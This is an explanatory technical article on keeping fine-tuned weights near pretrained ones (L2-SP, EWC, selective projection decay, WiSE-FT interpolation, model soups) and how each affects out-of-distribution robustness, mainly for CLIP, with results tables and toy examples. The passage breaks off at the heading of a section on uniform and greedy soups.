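# Keeping fine-tuned weights close to pretrained weights: how Mixout, random masking, LoRA and weight averaging affect robustness

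## What is lost when a pretrained model is fine-tuned, and how is the loss measured?

In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large and varied dataset, producing weights θ0, before they fit it to any particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training from θ0 on a smaller dataset for one task and ends at new weights θ. The difference Δ = θ − θ0 is the update. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change and nothing keeps θ close to θ0. This usually raises accuracy on new data of the same kind, but often lowers it on data for the same task from a different source. Some methods try to preserve the gain and avoid the drop by keeping θ close to θ0, though they define "close" differently.

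Most of the evidence on these methods comes from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on captioned images from the web so that an image and its caption produce similar vectors. To sort photographs of fruit, someone can write a caption for each class ("a photo of a lemon"), encode the captions, and assign each photograph to the class whose caption vector has the largest inner product with the photograph's vector. A pretrained model used this way, without further training on the task, is usually called a zero-shot model. The caption vectors, stacked into a matrix, serve as its output layer, which is the last linear step from features to class scores.

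In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested it on new ImageNet photographs and on four other collections that use some or all of ImageNet's classes.

| Test set | Contents | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) | Change (points) |
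|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs from the same source as the fine-tuning data | 68.2 | 83.7 | +15.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a later remake of the ImageNet test set | 62.0 | 73.9 | +11.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 46.6 | 47.1 | +0.5 |
| ImageNet-R | renditions such as paintings and sculptures, 200 classes | 76.4 | 65.0 | −11.4 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified, 200 classes | 51.6 | 40.0 | −11.6 |

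The top row gives in-distribution (ID) accuracy and the other four give out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Average OOD accuracy falls by only 2.6 points, from 59.1% to 56.5%, because the large gain on the near-copy of ImageNet offsets much of the losses elsewhere. An average OOD score therefore depends a good deal on which test sets it includes.

"In-distribution" here always refers to the fine-tuning data, even when the zero-shot model is being scored, which has never been trained on that data. For this reason, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms "reference distribution" and "shifted distribution" instead of "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution".

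### OOD loss and forgetting

Forgetting, unlike OOD loss, is a fall in accuracy on other tasks that the pretrained model could do and the fine-tuning data do not cover. For example, a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet shows forgetting if it gets worse at telling flower species apart, whereas getting worse at recognising sketches of ImageNet's classes is OOD loss.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues measured forgetting separately from OOD accuracy. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, they froze the image encoder, gave it a new output layer made from captions, and tested it on five other tasks (flowers, food, pets, textures and a set of common objects). Zero-shot CLIP averaged 75.4% on these tasks, compared with 71.4% for a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts the update to a low rank, and 67.7% for one fine-tuned with random masking, which trained a random tenth of the weights. Yet random masking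 had a slightly higher OOD average on the ImageNet variants, 60.5% against 59.9%, so less forgetting does not necessarily mean higher OOD accuracy.

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) does not keep the terms apart, and describes falls in accuracy on ImageNet variants as catastrophic forgetting. Its experiment shows how much the loss depends on what came before fine-tuning. The researchers took models that had all trained on ImageNet at some point, fine-tuned each on every ImageNet variant in turn, and tested it on the others each time. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet alone gained 1.3 points on average from full fine-tuning. The same architecture pretrained on LAION-2B, a web collection of some two billion images, lost heavily when the fine-tuning set was small, and ended below models with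 far less pretraining. The LAION-2B model started at 68.8% on ImageNet-R, against 38.0% for the ImageNet-only model, which would explain a larger fall but not a lower final accuracy.

### The test beds and their distance from CLIP's pretraining data

DomainNet holds images of the same categories in several styles. The experiments in later sections use four styles: photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. A model is fine-tuned on one style and tested on the other three, and this is repeated with each style as the training set. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP averages 70.1% accuracy in this setup and that full fine-tuning lowers the average to 61.5%.

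iWildCam is a very different case. It belongs to *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test beds for shifts that arise in practice, and consists of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 species to tell apart. The test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training images, so lighting, vegetation, camera angle and the mix of animals all change. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so that a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Zero-shot CLIP scores 12.7 on the new cameras, and full fine-tuning raises this to 36.4. There is little pretrained skill to protect on this task, and a method that holds the model too near θ0 may simply prevent it from learning.

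*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, including DomainNet, for comparing training algorithms under equal conditions. DomainBed holds out one domain and trains on all the others, whereas the DomainNet experiments above train on a single style, so results from the two are not comparable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and found that none of eight specialised algorithms beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, which is a reason to be cautious about small margins between methods.

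CivilComments, also part of *WILDS*, is the only text dataset among these. A classifier must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and it may learn to associate the mere mention of a demographic group with toxicity. The dataset marks eight such groups, and a model's score is its result on the group where it does worst. All the groups appear in the training data, but in unequal numbers, so the difficulty comes from a change in proportions (a subpopulation shift) rather than an unfamiliar source.

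Aminbeidokhti and colleagues use CLIP's zero-shot score on an image task as a proxy for how close the task is to CLIP's pretraining data. By this measure, DomainNet is near and iWildCam is far away. The proxy is rough, since a low score can also mean that the task is hard. There is more direct evidence for drawings and paintings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and ran it over about 200 million images from LAION, a public web collection. At least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million photographs, with renditions filtered out, and on a random LAION sample of the same size. On cleaned rendition test sets,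 the photograph-only model scored 17.8% and the other scored 39.6%. On photographs, their scores were within three points.

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and most of DomainNet are out of distribution only relative to the fine-tuning data, since CLIP has very probably seen many such images in pretraining. OpenAI's training set is not public, so LAION has to serve as a proxy for it. When accuracy on ImageNet-R falls after fine-tuning, most of what the model loses is something it learned directly in pretraining, so weights near θ0 should preserve it. There is much less reason to expect this on iWildCam.

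### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gave an early explanation of why fine-tuning does this damage. It compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the output layer. It analyses a linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B produces the features and v is the output layer. Each row of the gradient of the training loss with respect to B is a linear combination of training inputs, so if a direction u is perpendicular to all of those inputs, Bu never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that the training data cover, but the same output layer has to work with both the changed and the unchanged features.

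A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, which is correct except for its scale, and all the fine-tuning data lie on the x₁ axis. Linear probing learns an output weight of 2, which makes the model correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning from an output weight of 0 changes the output weight and the feature together. With very small steps, it ends at an output weight of about 1.25 and a feature of about 1.6x₁ + x₂, because no training example affects the coefficient of x₂. The resulting model is about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on the x₁ axis but wrong off it. Stopping early would not help, since the output weight rises from 0 to 1.25 and never gets near 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks with more parameters than the data can determine. When the features are good and the test data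 reach outside the span of the training data, the OOD error of fine-tuning stays above a positive bound throughout training, and this bound grows with the error of the initial output layer.

This suggests a remedy called LP-FT, which trains the output layer first and then fine-tunes everything. In the example, the output weight then starts fine-tuning at 2 and the training error is already zero, so the feature does not change. Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy ID and 59.3% OOD, linear probing 82.9% and 66.2%, and LP-FT 85.7% and 68.9%. Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on only two OOD sets, both designed to closely resemble the fine-tuning data. In one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167, and LP-FT cut both by a factor of nearly twenty. The ID features moved more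 than the OOD features, as the theory predicts, but the gap is modest, and the OOD features in a deep network plainly do not stay fixed as they do in the linear model.

LP-FT helps CLIP less, because the caption vectors already supply a sensible output layer. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues started from those vectors, LP-FT averaged 60.0% OOD on DomainNet, slightly below the 61.5% of full fine-tuning. A comparison across the two papers also suggests that starting from caption vectors helps. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from a random output layer and got 52.4% on ImageNet-R, while Aminbeidokhti and colleagues started from caption vectors and got 65.0%. Other settings differed too, so the output layer may not account for all of that gap. But 65.0% is still 11.4 points below the zero-shot model, so a poor initial output layer cannot be the whole cause of the loss,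 and methods that constrain the rest of the network may still help.

### Relative and effective robustness

Raw OOD accuracy reflects both robustness to the shift and general skill at the task, since a model that is better at the task tends to be better on shifted data as well. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points to the shift while the first loses 5.

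They define two measures. Relative robustness is the plain change in OOD accuracy that an intervention brings about,

τ = acc_OOD(with the intervention) − acc_OOD(without it).

Effective robustness is OOD accuracy beyond what the model's ID accuracy would predict,

ρ = acc_OOD − β(acc_ID),

where β is a curve fitted to ordinary models. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way, after a logit transformation of both accuracies, which makes the trend close to a straight line. A useful method needs both numbers to be positive, because ρ can rise while accuracy falls on both tests.

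Zero-shot CLIP is well above the curve. OpenAI's original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that zero-shot CLIP reduces the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers CLIP's effective robustness but does not eliminate it. The paper also cites work in which CLIP's advantage disappears when the baseline includes a second data distribution besides ImageNet, since effective robustness is always relative to the chosen baseline, β.

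Relative robustness also depends on the baseline. LoRA's OOD average of 59.9% on the ImageNet variants is 3.4 points higher than full fine-tuning's and 0.8 points higher than the pretrained model's. Both comparisons are fair, but only the second shows whether robustness was lost in fine-tuning. Researchers proposing a method tend to prefer the larger number.

### Choosing settings without looking at the test

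Every method here has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the stopping point and the strength of the constraint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ways of choosing them. On DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy when settings were selected on held-out data from the training domains, and 68.9% when they were selected on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept test-domain selection as valid benchmarking, because an OOD test is meant to use a domain that is unknown when the model is built. The gap of about two points is also larger than the differences between many of the methods being compared, so a paper that tuned its own method on the test domain and its rivals on ID data could report an advantage that came only from the tuning.

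ID validation data are a poor guide to which settings will work best OOD. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two learning rates, one ten times the other, and the results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under shift. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues chose among four learning rates, each ten times the last, so moving from one to the next could in principle change an OOD score by more than the gap between most of the methods they tested. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses ID validation because it prevents leaks, but acknowledges that it may not be the best way to pick a model. No better rule is generally accepted, and a method that is insensitive to its settings has a practical advantage that a table of best scores does not show.

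### What the methods constrain

A distance penalty (L2-SP) limits how far the weights move by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the squared distance between θ and θ0. Mixout has a related effect. At each training step, it replaces each weight with its pretrained value with probability p. Random masking trains only a fraction s of the weights, drawn once, and leaves the others at θ0, but it doesn't limit how far the trained weights move. LoRA limits the rank of the update by making the change to each weight matrix a product of two thin matrices of inner size r. Interpolation, model soups and moving averages don't constrain training and are applied to the weights it produces. Interpolation (WiSE-FT) keeps a fraction α of the update Δ, which gives θ0 + αΔ. A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same θ0, and a moving average (EMA) averages the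 weights along a single run. Some methods combine these ideas. For example, GMixout, which Aminbeidokhti and colleagues developed from Mixout, trains about a tenth of the weights at a time and pulls the model towards a moving average instead of θ0.

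## How do a distance penalty and interpolation keep a model near its pretrained weights?

A distance penalty and interpolation are the simplest ways to keep the fine-tuned weights θ near the pretrained weights θ0. Either can bring a model to a given distance from θ0, but they restrict different weights.

### The L2-SP penalty

Ordinary weight decay, which most training runs include, adds a term (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss and so pulls every weight towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that zero is the wrong target for a pretrained network, because a pull towards it encourages the weights to leave θ0. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), has its centre at θ0:

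L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²

Here L_task is the usual loss on the fine-tuning data. The extra term adds λ(θ − θ0) to the gradient, so the pull on each weight toward its pretrained value is proportional to the distance it has moved. With λ = 0 this is full fine-tuning, and with a very large λ the weights hardly move. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a Gaussian prior with its mean at θ0 and the same variance for every weight. A new output layer has no pretrained values, so Li and colleagues gave it ordinary weight decay.

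The experiments used image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet or on a large collection of scenes, then fine-tuned on small labelled datasets of dog breeds, indoor scenes and everyday objects. Every penalty centred on θ0 gave higher ID accuracy than weight decay towards zero, but the experiments did not measure OOD accuracy. One variant, L1-SP, penalises absolute instead of squared distance. It tends to leave some weights exactly at θ0, so it falls between L2-SP and freezing part of the network.

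The weights from which training starts matter, as well as the weights towards which the penalty pulls. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same penalty but started from random weights, and its results resembled those of training from scratch. A deep network's loss has many minima, and a pull towards θ0 does not by itself bring the network to the pretrained one.

The benefit also depends on how close the target task is to pretraining. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirms that L2-SP beats ordinary weight decay on Caltech, whose generic objects resemble ImageNet's. On datasets chosen because they differ from ImageNet, L2-SP did worse. For most penalty strengths, a mixture of the two worked best on those datasets, with ordinary weight decay on the upper layers so that they could specialise. Using L2-SP to fine-tune CLIP on iWildCam carries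 the same risk.

### Weighting the penalty by importance

L2-SP treats all weights alike, although some matter much more than others to what the pretrained model can do. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, gives each weight its own coefficient:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ0,ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, and it measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to weight i. To estimate it, a researcher runs the pretrained model on examples from its original task, squares the gradient of a label's log-probability with respect to weight i for each example, and averages the results. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), just 200 images gave a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

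The argument for this choice is Bayesian. The posterior distribution after the old task contains all the information the old data provide about the weights, so it should serve as the prior for the new task. Exact computation is infeasible for a deep network, so EWC approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with mean θ0 and precision Fᵢ for each weight. The more tightly the old data determine a weight, the more strongly the penalty pulls it toward θ0, while weights they barely determine can move almost freely. The diagonal form ignores interactions between weights.

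EWC was designed for learning tasks in sequence, where a model is also scored on the old tasks. Li and colleagues tried Fisher weighting for transfer to a single new task, but recommended the plain penalty as the standard baseline. They scored models only on the new task, so their tests could not measure how well EWC preserves performance on old ones. Computing the Fisher values for CLIP would also require its pretraining data, which is not public.

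### Applying the penalty only under a condition

A single λ for the whole network creates a dilemma, according to Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*. A large λ keeps every layer from fitting the target data, and a small one constrains no layer enough. Their alternative, selective projection decay, decides separately for each layer and each training step whether to apply any pull. It works as follows:

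1. Compute the gradient g of the task loss for the layer. The direction −g is the one in which the loss falls fastest.
2. Take the layer's displacement so far, θ − θ0.
3. Compute the inner product c = −gᵀ(θ − θ0). If c is positive, going further in the same general direction would lower the loss, so the layer takes its normal step and nothing pulls it back.
4. If c is negative, going further would raise the loss. The layer takes its normal step and then moves part of the way back towards θ0.

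Momentum can keep a layer moving away from its pretrained weights even after the gradient points back towards them, because Adam, the usual optimiser, follows a running average of past gradients.

The size of the pull depends on how much the last step increased the distance from θ0. If d is the distance before the step and d′ the distance after it, the layer gives up a share λr of its displacement, where

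r = max(0, d′ − d) / d′.

Suppose a step takes a layer from a distance of 2.0 from θ0 to 2.5. Then r = 0.2, and with λ = 1 the layer goes back to a distance of 2.0. A smaller λ lets the distance grow somewhat, and a λ above 1 can bring the layer closer to θ0 than it was before the step. This makes λ easier to set than in L2-SP, where its effect depends on the learning rate and the scale of the loss.

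The condition follows from treating λ in L2-SP as a trainable number. The derivative of the next step's loss with respect to λ then has the same sign as c, so a negative c means that a stronger pull would have lowered the training loss. To a first approximation, selective projection decay applies the penalty only where it doesn't raise the loss on the target data.

That is also a limitation, because the test uses only fine-tuning data. If moving a layer steadily lowers the loss on photographs, the method doesn't restrain it, even if each step makes the model worse at sketches. Early in training, the displacement is also so small that the sign of c means little. Even so, Tian and colleagues report that adding their method to Adam improved both ID and OOD results on several vision and language benchmarks. The method also combines easily with LoRA, which stores the update separately from θ0,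 so it can pull the update towards zero without keeping a second copy of the pretrained weights in memory.

### Interpolation and the WiSE-FT results

Interpolation keeps a share α of the update that full fine-tuning produced:

θ_α = θ0 + αΔ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ

At α = 0 this is the zero-shot model and at α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Interpolation produces a single network of the original size, so running it takes no extra compute. One training run lets you try every α, whereas each λ in a distance penalty needs its own run. Wortsman and colleagues named the method WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning", and tested it mainly on CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their results for ViT-B/16 show how accuracy changes with α. The OOD average covers the four ImageNet variants in the previous section and ObjectNet, a set of photos of objects in varied scenes.

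| α | ImageNet, ID (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of five OOD sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 80.1 | 54.6 | 63.0 |
| 0.40 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 53.8 | 63.5 |
| 0.50 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| 0.70 | 82.6 | 75.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
| 1 (full fine-tuning) | 81.3 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |

At α = 0.5, the model's average OOD accuracy is 4.9 points higher than the zero-shot model's and 9.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model's. Its ID accuracy, measured on ImageNet, is 13.4 points higher than the zero-shot model's and slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's. The second half of the update therefore lowers OOD accuracy without improving ID accuracy. A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, behaved similarly, scoring 86.8% ID and 76.9% OOD at α = 0.5, compared with 86.2% and 68.6% after full fine-tuning.

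With some other pretrained models, interpolation raised OOD accuracy but lowered ID accuracy. With ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP, α = 0.5 added 3.4 points OOD but lost 1.9 points ID. With a large classifier pretrained on Google's labelled JFT images, it added 2.3 points OOD but lost 2.5 ID. BASIC-L had the highest zero-shot OOD average of the models tested, at 84.1%. Fine-tuning lowered this to 76.3%, and α = 0.5 recovered most of the loss, reaching 83.4%.

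The iWildCam result is harder to explain by interpolation protecting pretrained skill. On the new cameras, zero-shot ViT-L/14 scored only 15.5 and full fine-tuning 39.9, yet α = 0.5 reached 46.1. The ID score rose too, from 52.1 to 55.8. This may be because full fine-tuning overshoots or picks up noise from its training data, and shrinking the update undoes some of that. Wortsman and colleagues also found ID gains of 0.6 to 2.8 points at α = 0.5 on seven ordinary image datasets, which is consistent with this explanation.

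### Why the path between the two models works

For most pairs of networks, this procedure fails completely. If two networks start from different random weights, a mixture of their weights usually does no better than guessing, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Networks that share part of their training history behave differently. Earlier work found that two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are connected by a straight line along which the error stays low, a property known as linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues found something similar between a pretrained model and its own fine-tuned descendant. On ImageNet and all five OOD sets, for every α,

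Acc(θ0 + αΔ) ≥ (1 − α)·Acc(θ0) + α·Acc(θ).

The right-hand side is the accuracy from picking one of the two models at random for each image, using the fine-tuned one with probability α. Interpolation never did worse than that, and for some α it did better than either model.

When fine-tuning changes only the output layer, the scores are linear in the trained weights, so mixing the two models' weights is exactly the same as mixing their scores. The mixture helps when the models make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is right. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The gap was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the zero-shot model on shifted data. When the two disagreed on shifted data, the mixture usually gave the zero-shot model's answer, except on ImageNet-V2, the near-copy of ImageNet.

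With full fine-tuning, the equivalence is approximate and holds only to the extent that Δ is small enough for the scores to change almost linearly along the path. This approximate equivalence makes it plausible that interpolation works but does not prove it. Wortsman and colleagues describe the shape of the loss surface and how it links ID and OOD error as open problems.

### Illustration: two weights

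A small made-up example shows how the two tools differ. A model has two independent weights, both with pretrained value 0 and target optimum 1. The task loss has curvature 9 in the first weight and 1 in the second:

L_task = ½·9(θ₁ − 1)² + ½·1(θ₂ − 1)²

Adding a distance penalty (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²) moves the minimum for a weight with curvature h to h/(h + λ). With λ = 1, the first weight ends at 9/10 = 0.9 and the second at 1/2 = 0.5. Interpolation at α = 0.7 puts both weights at 0.7. The penalized and interpolated solutions are about equally far from θ0, at distances of 1.03 and 0.99.

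The penalty therefore holds back the weights that least affect the loss on the target data and lets the others move nearly all the way to their fine-tuned values, while interpolation reduces every weight's change by the same proportion. The penalty gives a lower task loss, 0.17 against 0.45. In general, no other point at the same distance from θ0 has a lower task loss than the penalty's solution. The penalty is also better at removing drift that doesn't affect the task loss. If noise had moved a third weight, with no effect on that loss, to 0.5, the penalty would return it to 0, while interpolation would leave it at 0.35.

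How much the pretrained skills suffer depends on which weights they rely on. Suppose the loss on those skills is ½·9θ₁² + ½·1θ₂², so the weight that matters more to the target task also matters more to the pretrained skills. This loss is then 3.77 at the penalty's solution and 2.45 at interpolation's. If the coefficients 9 and 1 are swapped, the loss is 1.53 for the penalty and still 2.45 for interpolation.

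EWC would use this information directly. With importances of 9 and 1 and λ = 1, it leaves both weights at 0.5, as does interpolation at α = 0.5. In this simple setting, interpolation is equivalent to EWC if we assume that each weight's importance for the old skills is proportional to its importance for the new task. That assumption is reasonable when both tasks involve recognizing the same objects in different styles, but poor when the tasks have little in common. In real networks, weights interact and training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so the example shows only the tendency of each method.

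### The penalty and interpolation in the same experiment

Wortsman and colleagues made the main direct comparison by fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a range of learning rates, training lengths and stopping points, and with a distance penalty of varying strength. None of these settings matched the best combinations of ID and OOD accuracy that interpolation produced. This suggests that robustness depends on more than distance from θ0, since the penalty gets the lowest task loss for a given distance and should have done best if only distance mattered. The comparison with the penalty is plotted without tabulated accuracies, so it shows the ranking more clearly than the size of the gap.

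They also compared methods for training only the output layer, where runs take little enough compute to allow a wide search. A distance penalty, with strengths from 10⁻⁸ to 500, was in most cases slightly worse than distillation, which trains the model to match the zero-shot model's outputs. Interpolation matched or beat the alternatives that needed more compute.

Only other forms of weight averaging reached the interpolation curve. One was a moving average that starts from θ0. It reached the curve because, with decay β, it still gives θ0 a weight of β^T after T steps, which makes it identical to an ordinary (bias-corrected) moving average of the run, interpolated back to θ0 with α = 1 − β^T.

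The ranking may not carry over to other models. The experiment tested one architecture on a task where CLIP already performed well, and later work on object detectors found the order reversed for one of two architectures. Still, the experiment suggests that distance alone is a poor guide to robustness.

### Three applications from 2026

Researchers now also use interpolation on tasks far from ImageNet, with mixed results. The clearest success is in fashion search, where a model finds product photographs that match a text query. Xue and Xu (2026), in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, started from SigLIP2, a Google model of the same kind as CLIP, and fully fine-tuned it with an added distillation loss that kept its image vectors near the original ones. They then interpolated with α = 0.4. The scores below are recall at 10, the share of relevant products that appear among the first ten results.

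| Test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own catalogue, long queries | 0.679 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| Company's own catalogue, short queries | 0.660 | 0.659 | 0.738 |
| Fashion200k (OOD) | 0.261 | 0.248 | 0.286 |
| H&M (OOD) | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.136 |

The mixture beats both endpoints on every test. On short queries, the endpoints score about the same and the mixture scores nearly eight points higher than either, so the two models must have been strong on different queries. Xue and Xu chose α on the same benchmarks they report, which inflates the result a little, but any α from 0.3 to 0.6 beat all the comparison models. They work for the company that makes the model, and a language model judged relevance for Fashion200k.

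Object detectors tolerated much less. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on narrow domains with a couple of hundred images each. They then measured how many objects outside the new vocabulary the detectors still put a box around, which is a measure of forgetting, not of OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning lowered this measure on all four architectures tested. Mixing back a quarter of the pretrained model (α = 0.75 in the notation used here) raised it again in all six combinations of architecture and domain they tried. The mixing lowered mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, by at most 2.47 points on the target domain.

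Accuracy fell sharply when the weights were moved further toward the pretrained model. For YOLOX, one of the detectors, accuracy on a tabletop domain was 79.98 at α = 0.75, 66.61 at α = 0.5 and 24.18 at α = 0.25. Using α = 0.5, which works well for CLIP, would therefore have lowered accuracy by more than 13 points compared with α = 0.75. A likely reason is that the pretrained detector scored only 2.31 on this task and its final layers had the wrong classes. CLIP can build a sensible output layer from captions, so its pretrained and fine-tuned models are both working classifiers. The detectors had no pretrained counterpart for the new class-prediction weights, so Bui and colleagues carried these over from the fine-tuned model.

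Their study also examined batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale their internal signals with a running mean and variance. The network stores these statistics but does not learn them by gradient descent, so code that interpolates only trainable weights leaves them out. On YOLOX, including them in the interpolation accounted for about 35% of the recovered coverage on one domain and about 55% on the other. Recomputing them on target images, which is common advice, worked much less well, and on one domain it was worse than keeping the fine-tuned values. Copying the pretrained statistics outright lowered target accuracy by 14.5 points. The vision transformers in most CLIP experiments do not use batch normalisation, so they have no such statistics to interpolate.

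Bui and colleagues also compared interpolation with anchoring the weights during training, at matched target accuracy. Anchoring lost all 24 comparisons on YOLOX but won 22 of 24 on Faster R-CNN, another detector, so the results don't show that either approach is better for detectors in general.

*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) found no benefit from interpolation in speech recognition. Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech model, with LoRA on 875 hours of Turkish, then interpolated it towards the original with α from 0.3 to 0.7. On held-out speech from a corpus that had also supplied training data, the error rose with every step towards the base model. On FLEURS-TR, a separate collection of sentences read aloud, fine-tuning had raised the word error rate only from 8.26% to 8.34%, so interpolation had little to recover, and the rate at α = 0.7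 was 8.32%.

An earlier Turkish model from the same project did perform much worse than its unmodified base, with an error of 9.18% on clean FLEURS-TR recordings against the base's 6.55%. But Gündüz averaged that model with another fine-tuned model from the same line, not with the base. The averaged model's error was 8.71%, between those of the two models. Both had moved away from the base in related ways, and averaging them did not restore the accuracy they had both lost.

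### Choosing α without OOD data

The best α for ID accuracy is usually larger than the best α for OOD accuracy. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, mixed zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and found that ImageNet accuracy peaked at α = 0.5 and OOD accuracy at α = 0.3. Choosing either peak lowered accuracy on the other measure, by 1.6 points in one case and 3.6 in the other. In Wortsman and colleagues' results for the same architecture, the peaks are at higher values of α, about 0.7 for ID and 0.4 for OOD, but in the same order.

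Choosing α by ID validation accuracy therefore keeps too much of the update. Zhu and colleagues chose it this way for weight interpolation and got 82.5% ID and 60.6% OOD accuracy. The OOD figure is nearly three points below the best OOD average in the table above.

Their remedy chooses the mixture separately for each test image. They first collect the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model gets wrong. The closer a test image's features are to this collection, the more weight the fine-tuned model's prediction gets relative to the zero-shot model's. This raised the OOD average to 61.8% with ID accuracy at 82.3%. Because the method mixes predictions instead of weights, it has to run both models and search for near neighbours for every test image.

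A fixed α = 0.5 looks at least as good on these test sets. Wortsman and colleagues' model at that setting scored 81.7% on ImageNet (ID) and 63.0% OOD, which is 0.6 points lower ID and 1.2 points higher OOD. The results come from different papers, but the fully fine-tuned models in those papers had almost identical scores. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, and for both of their main CLIP models it was within about half a point of the best OOD average.

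A more general approach is to limit how far ID accuracy may drop and take the smallest α that stays within that limit. ID accuracy is nearly flat around its peak, so allowing a small drop makes a much lower α possible. Applied to Wortsman and colleagues' published results, a one-point limit gives α = 0.5 for ViT-B/16 and α = 0.4 for ViT-L/14. The resulting OOD averages are 63.0% and 77.3%, compared with the best possible 63.5% and 77.4%. Bui and colleagues tested the same idea on detectors by choosing α on five combinations of architecture and domain and applying it to the sixth. A one-point limit gave α between 0.73 and 0.75 every time, but α depended on the limit, ranging from about 0.85 for a quarter of a point to about 0.64 for five points. The rule carried over from one detector to another, but none of the detector values is near the 0.5 that suits CLIP.

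The best α also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the output layer on one example per class, the zero-shot model was better than the fine-tuned one and a small α worked best. With more examples, the best α rose.

A budget limits how much interpolation can reduce performance on the target task, but it doesn't measure whether moving back toward the pretrained weights helps on other data. In the Turkish speech project, one fine-tuned model had a lower error rate than its base on 120 clips from the same pools as the training data (7.5% against 8.0%), but a higher one on FLEURS-TR recordings with added noise and compression (12.2% against 10.9%). Gündüz recommends including at least one test set that someone else has produced independently of the training data. Trying several values of α on such a set requires no further training, but the set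 then no longer counts as an unseen test.

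## What does averaging several fine-tuned models add?

A model soup combines several fine-tuned models, whereas interpolation combines one fine-tuned model with the pretrained model. Developers often have several fine-tuned models already, because they usually fine-tune many times with different settings, keep the model that scores best on validation data and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the weights of these models instead. Like interpolation, this doesn't increase the compute needed to run the model.

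### Uniform and greedy soups

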